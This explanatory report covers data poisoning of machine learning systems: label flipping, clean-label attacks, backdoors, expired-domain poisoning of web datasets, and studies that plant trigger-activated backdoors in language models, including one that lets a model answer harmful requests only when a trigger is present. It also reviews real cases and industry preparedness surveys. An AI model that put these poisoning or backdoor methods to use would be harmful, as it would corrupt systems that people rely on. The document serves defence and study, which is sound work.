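# Why companies are poorly equipped to detect and respond to data poisoning of machine learning systems

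## What is data poisoning, and what would it take to detect and respond to it?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine learning model learns from. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples so that the finished model makes mistakes the attacker wants. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models, and a few cases have occurred outside the laboratory.

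### How a model learns, and who can touch the data

A hypothetical payments firm uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide which card payments to block. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, describes anti-fraud departments that work in much the same way.

Each past payment is a training example with features (the amount, the country, the age of the account, the number of cards seen at the same internet address) and a label, "fraud" or "genuine". If the model is a neural network, its internal numbers, called weights, start out random. A training program runs the examples through the network, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The program never checks whether the labels are correct, so if someone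 has marked a genuine payment as fraud, the weights shift towards blocking payments like it.

The firm's ML engineers (here, anyone who builds, trains or maintains models) keep some payments out of training and test the model on those. If it does well, they release it. Training from scratch is expensive, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two alternatives. A company can fine-tune, which means taking a model that someone else has trained and training it briefly on a smaller dataset of its own, or it can hand all the training to an outside service.

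The payments firm retrains its classifier on recent payments every Monday, because fraudsters who are blocked keep changing their method until something works. A weekly schedule is relatively slow, since Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain daily.

The labels come partly from the firm's own fraud investigators and partly from customers, who dispute charges with their banks. *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, from the newsletter ByteByteGo, describes the same arrangement at Stripe, a large payments company, whose model receives labels automatically when cardholders dispute charges. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that most genuine payments are labeled only after a fixed period, so leaving a charge undisputed also produces a label. The public therefore supplies many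 of the labels in the firm's training data.

This is an odd position for a security department. Conventional computer security keeps outsiders out with passwords and firewalls, whereas people who build datasets often invite them in, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe. At the payments firm the openings are roughly these:

| Where data enters | Who can touch it | What a corrupted item looks like on arrival |
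|---|---|---|
| Payments and disputes | Anyone with a card | A valid purchase, or an ordinary dispute |
| Investigators' verdicts | Employees, contractors | A closed case file |
| Bought-in data, such as lists of risky e-mail domains | The supplier, or whoever breaks into the supplier | A routine delivery |
| A pre-trained model that the firm fine-tunes | Its maker, and everyone who supplied the maker's data | A model that performs as advertised |
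| The firm's own training tables | Insiders and intruders | A database update |

A language model is trained in more stages, and outsiders can reach most of them. NIST describes pre-training on huge quantities of internet text, then fine-tuning on example answers written by people, then further training based on people's comparisons between answers. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's language model controls only that last step and inherits the rest. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviour in a pre-trained model survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

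### What attackers want, and how they get it

Some attackers try to make the model worse at everything. Researchers call this indiscriminate poisoning, or availability poisoning, because it can leave the model too inaccurate to use. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. A company ought to notice a drop that large, and NIST says standard performance figures usually reveal such attacks. But those figures are reliable only if the test labels are correct, and a firm that takes its test labels from the same disputes as its training labels may be testing the model on labels the attacker has also corrupted.

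Targeted poisoning is meant to cause a particular error without changing the model's other behavior. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods people with spam containing a rival's name until their spam filters start to discard the rival's real mail. At the payments firm, the target might be one stolen card, or one merchant whose honest customers the attacker wants the firm to turn away. NIST calls the second case subpopulation poisoning. It works on tabular data such as payment records by flipping labels, and larger target groups require more poisoned examples.

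A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a word, pattern or feature that the attacker has chosen. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published the best-known demonstration in 2017. Their traffic-sign classifier read signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow sticker on it. For a fraud model, the trigger could be an unusual combination of amount, e-mail pattern and merchant type. The attacker has to be able to put the trigger into the model's input later, which is difficult in some settings but easy for someone who can make a payment.

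The crudest method of data poisoning is label flipping, where the attacker changes labels or adds examples with wrong ones. A customer can do this without access to the firm's database by disputing a purchase they really made, which flips its label from legitimate to fraudulent.

Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because every corrupted example has a label that looks correct to a human reviewer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, introduced the targeted version. Suppose an attacker wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a parrot. They take a picture of a parrot and adjust its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like a parrot to a person but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the dog. Training on this picture with its correct label teaches the network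 to classify nearby representations as parrots, including the dog's. The attacker needs no inside access and can leave the pictures on the web for a data-collecting program to find.

It is less clear how far this carries over to payments. Cinà and colleagues note that the original method fails if the company also retrains the layers that compute the representation, although Goldblum and colleagues describe later methods that work against training from scratch. According to NIST, researchers have tried nearly all of the targeted clean-label techniques only on images. Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters can influence feature values only through what they do on the platform. A clean-label attack on the payments firm would probably be cruder and consist of real purchases that share some odd pattern, which the buyer pays for and never disputes. The firm would correctly label these purchases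 genuine.

A backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests because it has learned two tasks, the firm's and the attacker's, and the tests cover only the firm's. If none of 100,000 test payments contains the trigger, a model that approves every triggered fraud can score exactly as well as a clean one. The problem is worse if the engineers draw their test payments from the same stream as the training data, as a firm on a weekly cycle easily might. A few poisoned payments then end up in the test set with the attacker's labels, and the backdoored model is scored as correct for matching them.

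### Neighbouring problems

Accidental bad data can shift a model's weights in the same way as poisoning does, but there is no attacker to change tactics when the firm cleans it up. Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that opens the file, regardless of what the model has learned. Prompt injection places hostile instructions in text that a trained language model reads while in use. Poisoning a retrieval store means planting documents in the collection that a language model consults before it answers. Poisoning an assistant's memory means planting material in the notes it keeps between conversations.

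*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups data poisoning with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions, because in both cases data changes what a model does. For a defender, it matters more whether the model encounters the data during training or in use. Deleting a hostile document from a retrieval store stops the model from reading it, but deleting a poisoned row from a training table doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

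An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly can plant the same backdoor without leaving any poisoned data to find. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it is a borderline case of data poisoning.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

A detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad items that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much unless we also know how rare bad items are.

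Fraud detection itself shows why. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, puts fraud at around 1 in every 1,000 payments and says that the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. That is a very low false positive rate. But out of a million payments some 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are not, and 0.1% of 999,000 is another 1,000 or so. The system stops about as many honest payments as there are frauds to catch. (Plain accuracy is even less use here. A model that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate.)

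Poisoned examples may be much rarer than fraud. Suppose a week's training data holds a million payments, 100 of them poisoned, and the firm buys a detector that catches 90% of poisoned payments and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 90 poisoned payments and about 10,000 clean ones, so about one in 112 flagged payments would be poisoned. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 hours every week. Tax and colleagues say that fraud investigators are already short of time and that too many false alarms wear them out.

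The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If an attacker sends 200 triggered frauds and the model approves 190, the rate is 95%. This figure needs a baseline, because a clean model that catches 88% of frauds would still have approved about 24 of the 200. Researchers can compute the rate because they planted the trigger themselves, but the payments firm would have to find the trigger first.

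### What the firm's staff can see

The ML engineers see totals and trends: how much fraud last week's model caught, how many payments it blocked, and how the spread of amounts and countries has changed. If disputes at one merchant have doubled, the cause could be poisoning, a wave of stolen cards, or friendly fraud, which Stripe's *Fraud detection software* defines as a customer receiving the goods and then disputing the charge. Tax and colleagues add that seasonal habits, changes to the website, and updates to another model earlier in the purchase process can also shift the data overnight.

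The labels are unreliable even when nobody is attacking the system, so an engineer who looked for wrong labels would find many, nearly all of them not caused by poisoning. Some customers seldom read their card statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes, so frauds go into the table as genuine payments. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) adds that evidence from an account's behaviour can arrive days or weeks after the account is created, and that fraudsters who are probing a model may abandon accounts that look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify the label. The firm also doesn't learn whether the payments it blocks were fraudulent, because a blocked payment produces no dispute.

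The security staff, who handle the company's incidents, monitor log-ins, malware alerts, unusual traffic and changes to access rights. They have a fair chance of noticing an intruder who edits the training table. But they have nothing to notice when a poisoner pays with a card and then disputes the charge, because the account is real, the bank forwards the dispute as usual, and nobody has broken in.

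Neither group sees the connection between particular rows and a particular behaviour of the model. The engineers have the rows and the weights, but their tools don't link the two. The security staff could perhaps establish that forty accounts belong to one person, if they had a reason to look, but they wouldn't ordinarily ask how data from those accounts had affected a classifier. Investigators are little help with a backdoor either, because they may never see a fraud that the model scores as safe.

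### Four tasks for a defence

The firm would first want to keep bad data out. Cinà and colleagues recommend ordinary access control, so that only trusted people can change or approve training data, and audit trails that record who did what. For the disputes, which have to come from the public, the firm would need provenance, a record of where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards.

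Some bad data will get in regardless, and the firm then has to find it among a million clean rows, with few enough false alarms that people can check them. It can only do this if it has the training data, which it probably doesn't if it bought a pre-trained model.

Detecting the effect of poisoning in a model is a separate task from finding corrupted data, and it may be the only one the firm can do if it bought the model. Someone has to examine the current classifier and decide whether it contains an unintended rule, without knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish methods that identify corrupted examples from methods that flag corrupted models. A tool that is good at one of these tasks can be useless for the other. Cinà and colleagues warn that a defence generally mitigates only one attack.

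The last step is to repair the model. The firm has to work out which rows did the damage and since when, remove their influence, and keep blocking fraud in the meantime. Restoring a model from two months ago may be the right first move, but that model wasn't trained on the fraud methods that have appeared since. The poisoned rows are also still in the table, so the next Monday's retraining would bring the problem back.

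## Has poisoning happened outside the laboratory, and how little data does it take?

People have tried to poison live systems, but few cases are publicly documented and most of those are doubtful. The evidence that poisoning is feasible is much stronger. In 2023 an outsider could have bought control of thousands of images in a well-known training dataset for $60, and in 2025 researchers used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model.

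### Attacks on live systems

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit, is the usual place to look for cases. By July 2026 its cases were numbered from 0 to 67. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's entries, lists three cases of data poisoning on its page *Poison Training Data*. One is an exercise by researchers, which leaves two incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and a flood of odd files on the malware-sharing site VirusTotal in 2020. The ten newest cases in *ATLAS* are also all exercises, and none concerns training data.

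Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in learning from conversation. In less than a day it was praising Hitler. Tay posted its output in public, so nobody needed a detector to notice the problem. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. The company blamed a "coordinated attack" by a group of users, who were plainly trying to make the bot offensive.

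It is less clear that the users who abused Tay poisoned it. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, which would count as poisoning if the abuse changed what the model had learned. But CNN also reported that users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. Some of the worst tweets may have been echoes of this kind, which the bot hadn't learned, so Lakera, a security company, seems too confident in calling Tay "a clear instance of data poisoning".

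VirusTotal is a closer parallel to the payments firm, because outsiders supply the data and other people's products supply the labels. Users upload suspicious files, and many antivirus products scan each one and give a verdict. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands money. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which records when a program was built. Someone had taken one piece of ransomware and run it through a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce mutant copies.

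An early version of the entry, filed as *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and adds that several antivirus vendors began to classify the altered copies as ransomware, although most wouldn't run. According to this version, the copies had poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise that ransomware family. That is plausible, since a model trained on broken files labelled "ransomware" could learn to raise alarms about harmless ones. But the entry contains no measurement of any model before and after, no account of how long the files had been arriving before McAfee noticed, and no motive. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown, and someone only testing the rewriting tool might have left the same traces.

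The claims from 2025 and 2026 are more dramatic but harder to use as evidence. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an April entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a covert industry that allegedly injects false data and backdoors into large AI models. The AI-generated summary asserts malicious intent but doesn't identify a model or victim, or explain who exposed the industry or how long it had been running. Trend Micro, another security company, writes that a case it submitted to MITRE "is based on a real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted model. PromptRiskDB doesn't list that case under training data poisoning, and Trend Micro's claim alone isn't enough to count it as an incident.

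Other reports of poisoning describe different problems. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who published an invented article about reporters who compete at eating hot dogs, with the journalist ranked first. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Developers don't retrain large language models overnight, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web while they answered. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites malware discovered in a popular model repository in May 2026 as evidence that the threat "is no longer theoretical." Malicious code in a model file is a separate threat from poisoned training data.

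The best-documented case of 2026 is Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. Its organisers announced it themselves, and researchers have found some of its output in a public web archive. A laboratory study inspired its founders, so this section covers the laboratory work first.

### What it costs to reach a training set

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could gain that ability.

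Carlini and colleagues looked first at image datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million web addresses with captions. The list doesn't include the images, so everyone who wants to train on them has to download them, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who train on the dataset receive a different picture from the one its makers saw.

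In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to compile the list of images, and some of the sites had lapsed while they worked.

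The researchers then bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none, because their server returned an error message for every image request.

To find out what such an attack would have done, they altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They changed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but left the captions alone because someone who buys domains can't edit those. In one test, they tried to make the model put a particular picture in the wrong category, which worked 60% of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

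Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that developers train on snapshots of it. Wikipedia takes these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the process will reach a given article and edit it just before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false version permanently.

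The researchers alerted the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six have since adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't find out whether the model's maker used those checks.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to poison an enormous amount of text to affect a language model, because these models train on so much of it. Earlier experiments set the poison at a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At around 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 poisoned documents.

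Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong, at least for the backdoors they tried. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The total includes repeats and some variations in the amount of clean text.

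The backdoor was harmless. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly using perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

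The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues suggest that large models make up for the extra clean data by learning more from each example. Clean text also never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it, which probably helps the attacker.

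The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly on their share of the data. Fine-tuning matters more to an ordinary company because it is the training the company is likely to do itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the Llama tests, the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

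A bigger dataset therefore doesn't protect a company against a backdoor. It may even increase the risk, because it usually draws on more sources that an attacker could reach. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in a Wikipedia snapshot, which would be far more than 250 documents.

The study has important limits. The researchers write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". They put the documents into the training data themselves, and they didn't check whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the further training that a commercial model receives before release. Earlier findings on this are mixed. In the researchers' German test, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also studied only simple behaviours.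 A backdoor that made an AI agent take a harmful action in one specific situation might need many more examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one kind of backdoor in models much smaller than today's largest, so we can't assume the same number for a fraud classifier that learns from tables of payments. The advice to count poisoned examples rather than percentages still seems likely to apply. The payments firm has a million rows a week, and it would be unwise to assume it is safe because an attacker controls only a few hundred of them.

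### Poison that is already on the web

Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported the launch of Poison Fountain in January, a few months after the October 2025 paper appeared. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes the technology news site The Register, describes the founders as industry insiders, including an anonymous employee of a major US technology company. The founders drew on the October 2025 paper, in which 250 documents taught the models one response to one trigger and left their other output coherent. The Register's summary of the paper, that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality", is therefore not strictly accurate.

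A website owner who dislikes AI companies sets the site to recognise their crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and passes the crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new page of text or code for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these pages and checked 322 by hand. Of the pages they checked, 68% contained at least one planted error, such as a call to a software function that doesn't exist, a made-up sports team, or a program that does the opposite of what it should.

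They also studied two crawler tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but their pages can still end up in a training set, so they show how far junk can get after a crawler collects it.

To see how far it had spread, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their training text. They knew of eight addresses where Reddit users said they were running such tools. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three of these addresses: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. The researchers found one independent website running Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it.

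Developers filter the archive before they train on it, so the team searched part of FineWeb, a large public dataset that has already been filtered. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one tarpit page, which contained Nepenthes nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". They couldn't have found Poison Fountain there, because that version of FineWeb ends in June 2025, before the service existed.

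Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the published filters of three text datasets and ran samples through them. These are the shares that got through:

| Material | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages, modelled on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
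| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The filters reject Poison Fountain's text mostly because it looks like documentation, so the low figures are not evidence that some filters catch poison. The FineWeb filters reject honest documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's text, and the other two sets of filters reject it nearly as often. One rule, for instance, discards pages on which too many of the "words" contain no letters. The unfiltered pages, by contrast, do badly because only 28% of them are in English. Punctuation mattered more than whether the text made sense. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit with text of their own, 92% of its pages passed the FineWeb filters if their paragraphs ended in a full stop, and 16% passed if they didn't.

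The results for code were worse for defenders. Filters modelled on those of StarCoder2, a project that trains models to write programs, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Errors were about as common in the code that passed as in the code before filtering. The filters check whether a program is well formed, but not whether it is correct. This part of the evidence has a gap, because StarCoder2 takes its data from public code repositories and someone would first have to upload the faulty programs there.

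The team also ran poisoned examples from three published research attacks through the filters, and they passed at nearly the same rate as their clean versions. This is perhaps the most useful result for a company, because other researchers had already shown that those attacks change how models behave.

There is no evidence yet that Poison Fountain has damaged a model, though the intent is public and the poison has reached a major source of training data. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on its output. Fourteen archived pages with fourteen unrelated mistakes are unlikely to do much, since they don't repeat a pattern as the 250 documents did.

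### Are attacks rare, or do they go unseen?

The simplest explanation for such a short list is that few people attempt poisoning, because it is slow and its results are uncertain. A criminal who wanted to poison the payments firm's model would have to pay for real purchases, wait for the Monday retraining, and hope that the new model had learned what the criminal intended. Buying another stolen card is quicker. Even among committed opponents of AI, only a minority are interested in poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about concrete actions against AI, and only 151 of them involved data poisoning. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half the posts in the project's forum.

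At least one team has also searched for real attacks. Carlini and colleagues realised that criminals might already be using their expired-domain attack, so they looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of about three million images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, where about 180 million images had changed in some way, they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and saw nothing malicious. This is stronger evidence than a lack of news reports, because they knew what to look for, but it covers only one method of attack on two datasets, up to 2022.

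The other explanation is that the list contains only attacks that were impossible to miss. Tay insulted people in public, and the VirusTotal files arrived in a burst, all with the same timestamp. A careful backdoor produces no such signal. The payments firm's case shows that neither the engineers' accuracy tests nor the security team's alerts would reveal it. Even Zhang and colleagues, who were looking for Poison Fountain, could find its pages only because they knew the address. The text is different every time, so they had no fixed wording to search for.

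A company that found poisoning would also have reasons to keep quiet about it. Some companies have reported poisoning incidents in surveys, but Vectra AI checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how common such attacks are.

How much we can infer from the scarcity of reports depends on how often staff would notice a successful attack. If they noticed and reported half of all backdoors, five attacks would have only about a 3% chance of producing no reports. If they noticed and reported one in a hundred, 100 successful attacks would still have a better than one-in-three chance of producing none. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the second seems more realistic for targeted attacks. The short list of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that crude, noisy poisoning is uncommon, but very weak evidence about backdoors.

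Companies could test how often they miss poisoned data. The payments firm might add a few hundred harmless poisoned rows to a test copy of its training table, without warning the people who check it, and see whether anyone notices. If enough firms did this, researchers could estimate how many real attacks go unseen.

An outside audit would be more direct. Investigators could test their detection methods on planted backdoors, then use them to examine a random sample of companies' datasets and models. If the methods caught most of the planted backdoors but found nothing in several hundred real systems, attacks would almost certainly be rare. A handful of discoveries would suggest that attacks are not rare, particularly if the affected companies had not noticed them. Incident reports would also help if they included the number of companies that had looked for poisoning and found none.

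Evidence might come from the attackers. Criminals who sell a service tend to advertise it, and police who seize their servers can read their messages. If poisoning were a working business, as the OECD entry alleges, investigators should eventually find price lists, customers, and sellers who can show that a particular model's behaviour changed.

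## How prepared are companies, according to surveys and interviews?

Most organisations in the main interview study had no proper tools against attacks on their machine learning systems, and few had staff who understood those attacks. Surveys of individual practitioners also found that few knew much about these attacks. But the samples are small and not random, and most of the answers date from mid-2023 or earlier. The questions also tend to group data poisoning with other attacks, such as copying a company's model.

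### Tools, staff and know-how

The study that comes closest to measuring preparedness is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), written by Microsoft employees. The researchers interviewed 28 organisations, speaking at each to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who in some organisations were the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and the researchers chose only organisations that had already invested fairly heavily in machine learning. Such a group would probably be better prepared than the average company.

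All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

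The paper gives two counts for its main result. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the findings, the count is 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't give a satisfactory answer. The higher count apparently treats those three as lacking tools. The percentages are almost identical (89% and 88%), but 22 of 25 is the safer figure because it leaves those three out.

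The figures are also ambiguous because the paper's table reports the same 22 and 3 as answers to the question "Do you secure your ML systems today", which is slightly different from asking whether a company has good tools. A company could be doing its best with poor tools, or own good ones that nobody uses.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits, such as Google's TensorFlow, had been tested against attacks. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle security. Microsoft sells such services and security products, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but the paper doesn't promote a product. It is mostly a request to other researchers for things that security staff lacked, including a shared catalogue of attacks and tools to investigate and repair a compromised model. MITRE's *ATLAS*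 has since partly supplied the catalogue.

### What people fear and what they have seen

The Microsoft team also went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect each organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model theft with 6. Another four votes went to "backdoored ML", which overlaps with poisoning. (The votes add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could pick only one attack, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.)

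Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first partly because of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. A medium-sized financial technology company told them it worried about its system making inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". However, Tay may not have been a case of poisoning.

Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reported an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, who also rated poisoning as more relevant to their work than the other attacks in the questionnaire. But the researchers couldn't randomise the order of the attacks, so poisoning always came first, and they suspect that participants gave lower ratings as they got tired. The ratings still contain some information, because the researchers included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, and participants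 rated it far lower than the real ones. Participants also rated backdoors lower than ordinary poisoning, although a company is less likely to notice a backdoor.

The survey had opened with a free-text question about the most pressing security challenges in participants' work with AI. Poisoning came up only seven times in the answers, while ordinary security problems such as access control came up 35 times. Most people seem to worry about poisoning only when someone describes it to them.

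Grosse and colleagues then asked whether participants had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said yes, but most of their descriptions had little to do with machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described conventional attacks, such as someone hijacking a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine were too vague to classify. Three described inputs that had fooled a finished model, and in two of those cases the participants doubted it was deliberate.

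That leaves two descriptions of poisoning. One participant wrote only that machine learning systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs". The other described employees of a partner company who label training data, feel threatened by automation, and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Sabotaging the labels counts as poisoning, though stalling only delays the project. The labellers are authorized to use the system, so a security team watching for intruders would have no reason to investigate them.

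Two out of 139 is about 1.4%, but this isn't a good estimate of how often poisoning happens. The survey asked people to describe only the most severe circumvention, and 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one, so some cases of poisoning may have gone unmentioned. Participants also couldn't report an attack that neither they nor their colleagues had noticed. Up to 35 were academics with no experience in industry, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a company.

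A company might easily mistake an accident for an attack. In another reply, a participant described a malware detector that performed worse than its predecessor because one family of malware had become too common in its training data. The problem looked "kind of like a poisoning attack", but a badly configured filter had caused it.

### Who can reach the training data?

In the 2022 survey, 14 participants thought poisoning was irrelevant to them because outsiders couldn't access their training data, which was the most common reason given. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them, and five relied on people checking the data.

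*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether third parties can access companies' data. It surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, of whom 201 answered every question. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. Most backdoor attacks require access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which only 4.7% gave third parties.

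These figures describe access to the finished dataset, however, and a company can lock up a dataset after filling it with material from the open web. The researchers therefore looked at where the inaccessible data had come from:

| Share of training data from public sources | Practitioners whose training data was inaccessible |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
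| 25–50% | 5.0% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10.0% |
| Under 1%, unknown or no answer | 10.7% |

At least 42% of the people who said outsiders couldn't reach their data had taken some of it from places that outsiders may be able to reach. The expired-domain attack, for example, requires no access to the company.

The payments firm would also have trouble with this question, because its training table is password-protected but customers supply many of the rows and labels. An engineer there would probably choose "under access control". The resentful labellers in the 2022 survey wouldn't show up in the answers either, because they worked for a partner and had permission to edit the labels. The share of companies that an attacker could poison must therefore be larger than 6.6%, though we can't work out from the survey how much larger. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured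 only the channels practitioners know about.

The researchers mainly wanted to compare companies' practices with the assumptions in academic research. For those assumptions, they used a review by Cinà and colleagues, which covered 16 studies of poisoning and 32 of backdoors. The attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data in 13 of the poisoning studies and 20 of the backdoor studies, and more than 30% in the other three poisoning studies. Few practitioners drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Most drew either less or much more. The researchers conclude that academics are often too generous to the attacker, and they call for more work on attacks that alter less than 10% of the data.

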